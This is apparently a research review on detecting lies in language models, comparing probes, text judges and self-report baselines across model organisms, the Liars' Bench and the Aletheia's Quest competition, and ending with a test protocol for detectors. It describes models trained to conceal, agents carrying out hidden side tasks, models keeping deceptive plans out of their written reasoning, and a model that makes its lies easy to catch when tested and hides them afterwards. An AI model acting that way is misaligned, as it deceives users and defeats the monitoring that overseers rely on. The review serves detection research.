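Hollinsworth and colleagues tested one method that needed no labelled examples of lying. They asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the log-probabilities of "No" and "Yes". The method's median AUROC over the eight organisms was 0.913, slightly above the 0.908 of their most flexible probe. The reasoning monitor had already selected the clearest cases, which probably helped both methods. Still, a label-free detector that needs access to activations should have to outperform this method to justify the extra work.

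Neither study tested a distance from trusted examples or a complexity score. Cooney and colleagues' model organisms would suit such a test because their datasets include control questions that the models should answer honestly, such as whether a gender model knows the user's age. A builder could use half of these answers to define normal behaviour, then see whether the lies score higher than the other half. To check that the topic of gender isn't causing the higher scores, the builder could put the same questions to the original Qwen, which wasn't trained to conceal anything.

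### *Liars' Bench* and Aletheia's Quest

*Liars' Bench* covers both prompted and trained lies, and varies what the lie is about and why the model tells it. According to Cooney and colleagues, it found balanced accuracy near chance in many settings for activation probes and unrelated questions, the two families of detectors that they later tested. It also defines lying more loosely than they do, counting a model as lying if it holds the contrary belief in any context, whereas they require the model to hold that belief in the context of the lie.

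In July 2026, teams competed to build lie detectors in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest*, which adopted the *Liars' Bench* definition that an assistant lies if it states something it believes to be false. The organisers measured a model's beliefs by asking it for the same knowledge repeatedly, including without pressure to lie. They commissioned the datasets from nine independent teams, and in their call for proposals, *Red Team*, they requested lies that the models had generated themselves.

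EleutherAI, which entered a team, objects that this definition ignores intent. In one example from *Liars' Bench*, a model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. This counts as a lie under the definition, although nobody who read the whole reply would be misled. A sarcastic remark about lovely weather during heavy rain would also count.

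The competition had two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, with answers from Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron models. The next table shows EleutherAI's reported AUROCs, averaged over the three model families.

| Method | Reads | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge | Text | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| Baseline unrelated questions | Model's replies | 0.587 | 0.548 |
| Baseline self-evaluation | Model's replies | 0.503 | 0.524 |
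| Baseline probe, average activation | Activations | 0.746 | 0.543 |
| Baseline probe, follow-up question | Activations | 0.740 | 0.523 |
| Baseline "did you lie?" probe | Activations | 0.561 | 0.569 |
| EleutherAI, text only | Text | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| EleutherAI, with internals | Text and internals | 0.987 | 0.903 |

On Iris, a simple judge left little room for improvement. On Notus, every baseline was close to chance, but EleutherAI's text-only method reached an AUROC of 0.885. It used a judge with 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the models being tested. The judge answered the question without seeing the reply, then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims. It then classified the reply as honest or deceptive twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time to cancel any preference for one position. Adding information from the tested model's internals raised the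 AUROC on Notus by only 0.018.

Scores differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. On Iris, the baseline "did you lie?" probe scored 0.854 with Qwen and 0.338 with Gemma, where it rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. After the competition, EleutherAI ran five linear probes on a wider collection of datasets. Each probe did very well on at least one dataset and reversed significantly on at least one other. Someone building a detector without labels would have no warning of such a reversal, because detecting it requires examples of deception from the new setting.

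EleutherAI led both tracks for most of the month, but a team called SAIN overtook it on the last day, scoring about 0.97 using internals and 0.95 using text alone. The organisers planned to rank the teams on private test data but had not announced that ranking when EleutherAI published its account. The validation scores probably overstate performance on new data, since teams could submit every 30 minutes and EleutherAI built around 290 variants of its detectors.

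### How a judge can succeed without evidence of a lie

Text-only judges did well as much because of the tests as because of their own ability. Most of the competition's lies concerned general knowledge, so a judge could check the facts and assume that the suspect model knew them too. A judge using this method would wrongly flag an honest error as a lie if the judge knew the subject and the suspect didn't.

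EleutherAI tested how well this shortcut works, using 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it got wrong every time. The researchers attached the same reply to all 120, an apology for not knowing the answer, so the wording could not reveal which replies were false. The reply was false for the first group and true for the second. Three judges still separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether a 9-billion-parameter judge could answer the question did better, at about 0.82, because models tend to answer the same questions correctly.

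An internal score could reflect the same pattern instead of deception. In this dataset, every false denial follows a question that is easy for Gemma, and every honest one follows a question that is hard for it. A measure of how familiar the question was would therefore appear to detect lies, while a complexity score that rose with difficulty would rate honest denials as more deceptive than false ones. Matching questions by difficulty would remove this problem only if the tester could still establish which answers the model knew.

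Text-only methods do worse when the evidence isn't common knowledge. Hollinsworth and colleagues instructed agents to carry out hidden side tasks during ordinary office and computing work, and compared probes with monitors that could read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. On one set of scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor 0.977. The practical difference was larger. At a false positive rate of 1%, a probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25–28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the text monitor Kimi K3 did. The thresholds came from the harmless steps in the same test, so the rates might be worse on new tasks. Some commercial models made poor monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests.

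### If written reasoning becomes a worse guide

Developers currently rely heavily on what models write. Anthropic also monitored Mythos Preview's internal features, but it had selected them with contrast pairs, so this check relied on labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of training that accidentally put pressure on models' written reasoning. They also cite research finding that models can do more without written reasoning.

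If models learn to keep deceptive plans out of their reasoning, testing will suffer as well as monitoring, because judges will miss more lies and researchers will lose their most common source of labels. A detector's measured performance could then stay high because the lies it misses are no longer in the test. Internal scores would be more valuable, but it would be harder to prove that they work.

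### A minimum test protocol

A detector's builder can't remove all of this uncertainty but can avoid hiding it in a single number. The following steps are a reasonable minimum.

1. **Write down what counts as deception and what evidence of belief is acceptable.** Store the evidence with each example and allow an "unresolved" label. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) had GPT-4o mark responses as honest, ambiguous or deceptive and then removed the ambiguous ones. That makes a test easier than real use. If a detector is right on 72 of 80 clear cases but only half of 20 ambiguous ones, its accuracy falls from 90% to 82% when the ambiguous cases are included.

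2. **Use at least two settings that get their labels in different ways.** A trained organism with checked beliefs and a censored model would be a better combination than two backdoors. A backdoor is still useful for finding out whether the code works at all.

3. **Fix every choice before opening the final test set.** This includes the layer, the token position, the threshold and whether a high or low score means deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* includes a comparison in which it runs every probe on a dataset and reports the best, which it correctly calls an oracle evaluation. If ten useless detectors each have a measured AUROC with a standard error of 0.05, the best of them will average about 0.58 by luck, assuming independent errors.

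4. **Run text-only baselines on the same examples.** One judge should see the conversation and any written reasoning, and another the conversation alone. A third should see only the question, since success there means that the question gives the label away. A simple classifier based on word frequencies can reveal differences in style. A baseline below 0.5 needs care: Kumar notes that his text classifier fell below chance on the two larger models, which exaggerated the apparent gain from activations.

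5. **Ask the model whether it answered truthfully.** This costs little, needs no labels, and nearly matched the best probes in one study while an apparently similar baseline did no better than chance in another. The detector should improve on it or catch different lies.

6. **Repeat the controls for difficulty, length, role and wording.** A detector that fails them may still be useful for finding unusual outputs, but the builder shouldn't report it as a deception detector.

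7. **Report each setting separately.** Give the AUROC, the share of lies caught at the threshold chosen from trusted data, and the false positive rate, with intervals. Catching 35 of 50 lies is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 81%. Even that range applies only to lies from the same model and setting, so 50 more answers from one organism are worth less than a few answers from each of several new ones.

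8. **Let another team try to defeat the detector.** Cooney and colleagues did not train their organisms to evade detection, and they name this as an important next step. The attacking team should be free to train a model against the score, provided that it can still show what the model believes. It should also check whether the model recognises the test, because a capable model could make its lies easy to catch during an evaluation and hide them better afterwards.
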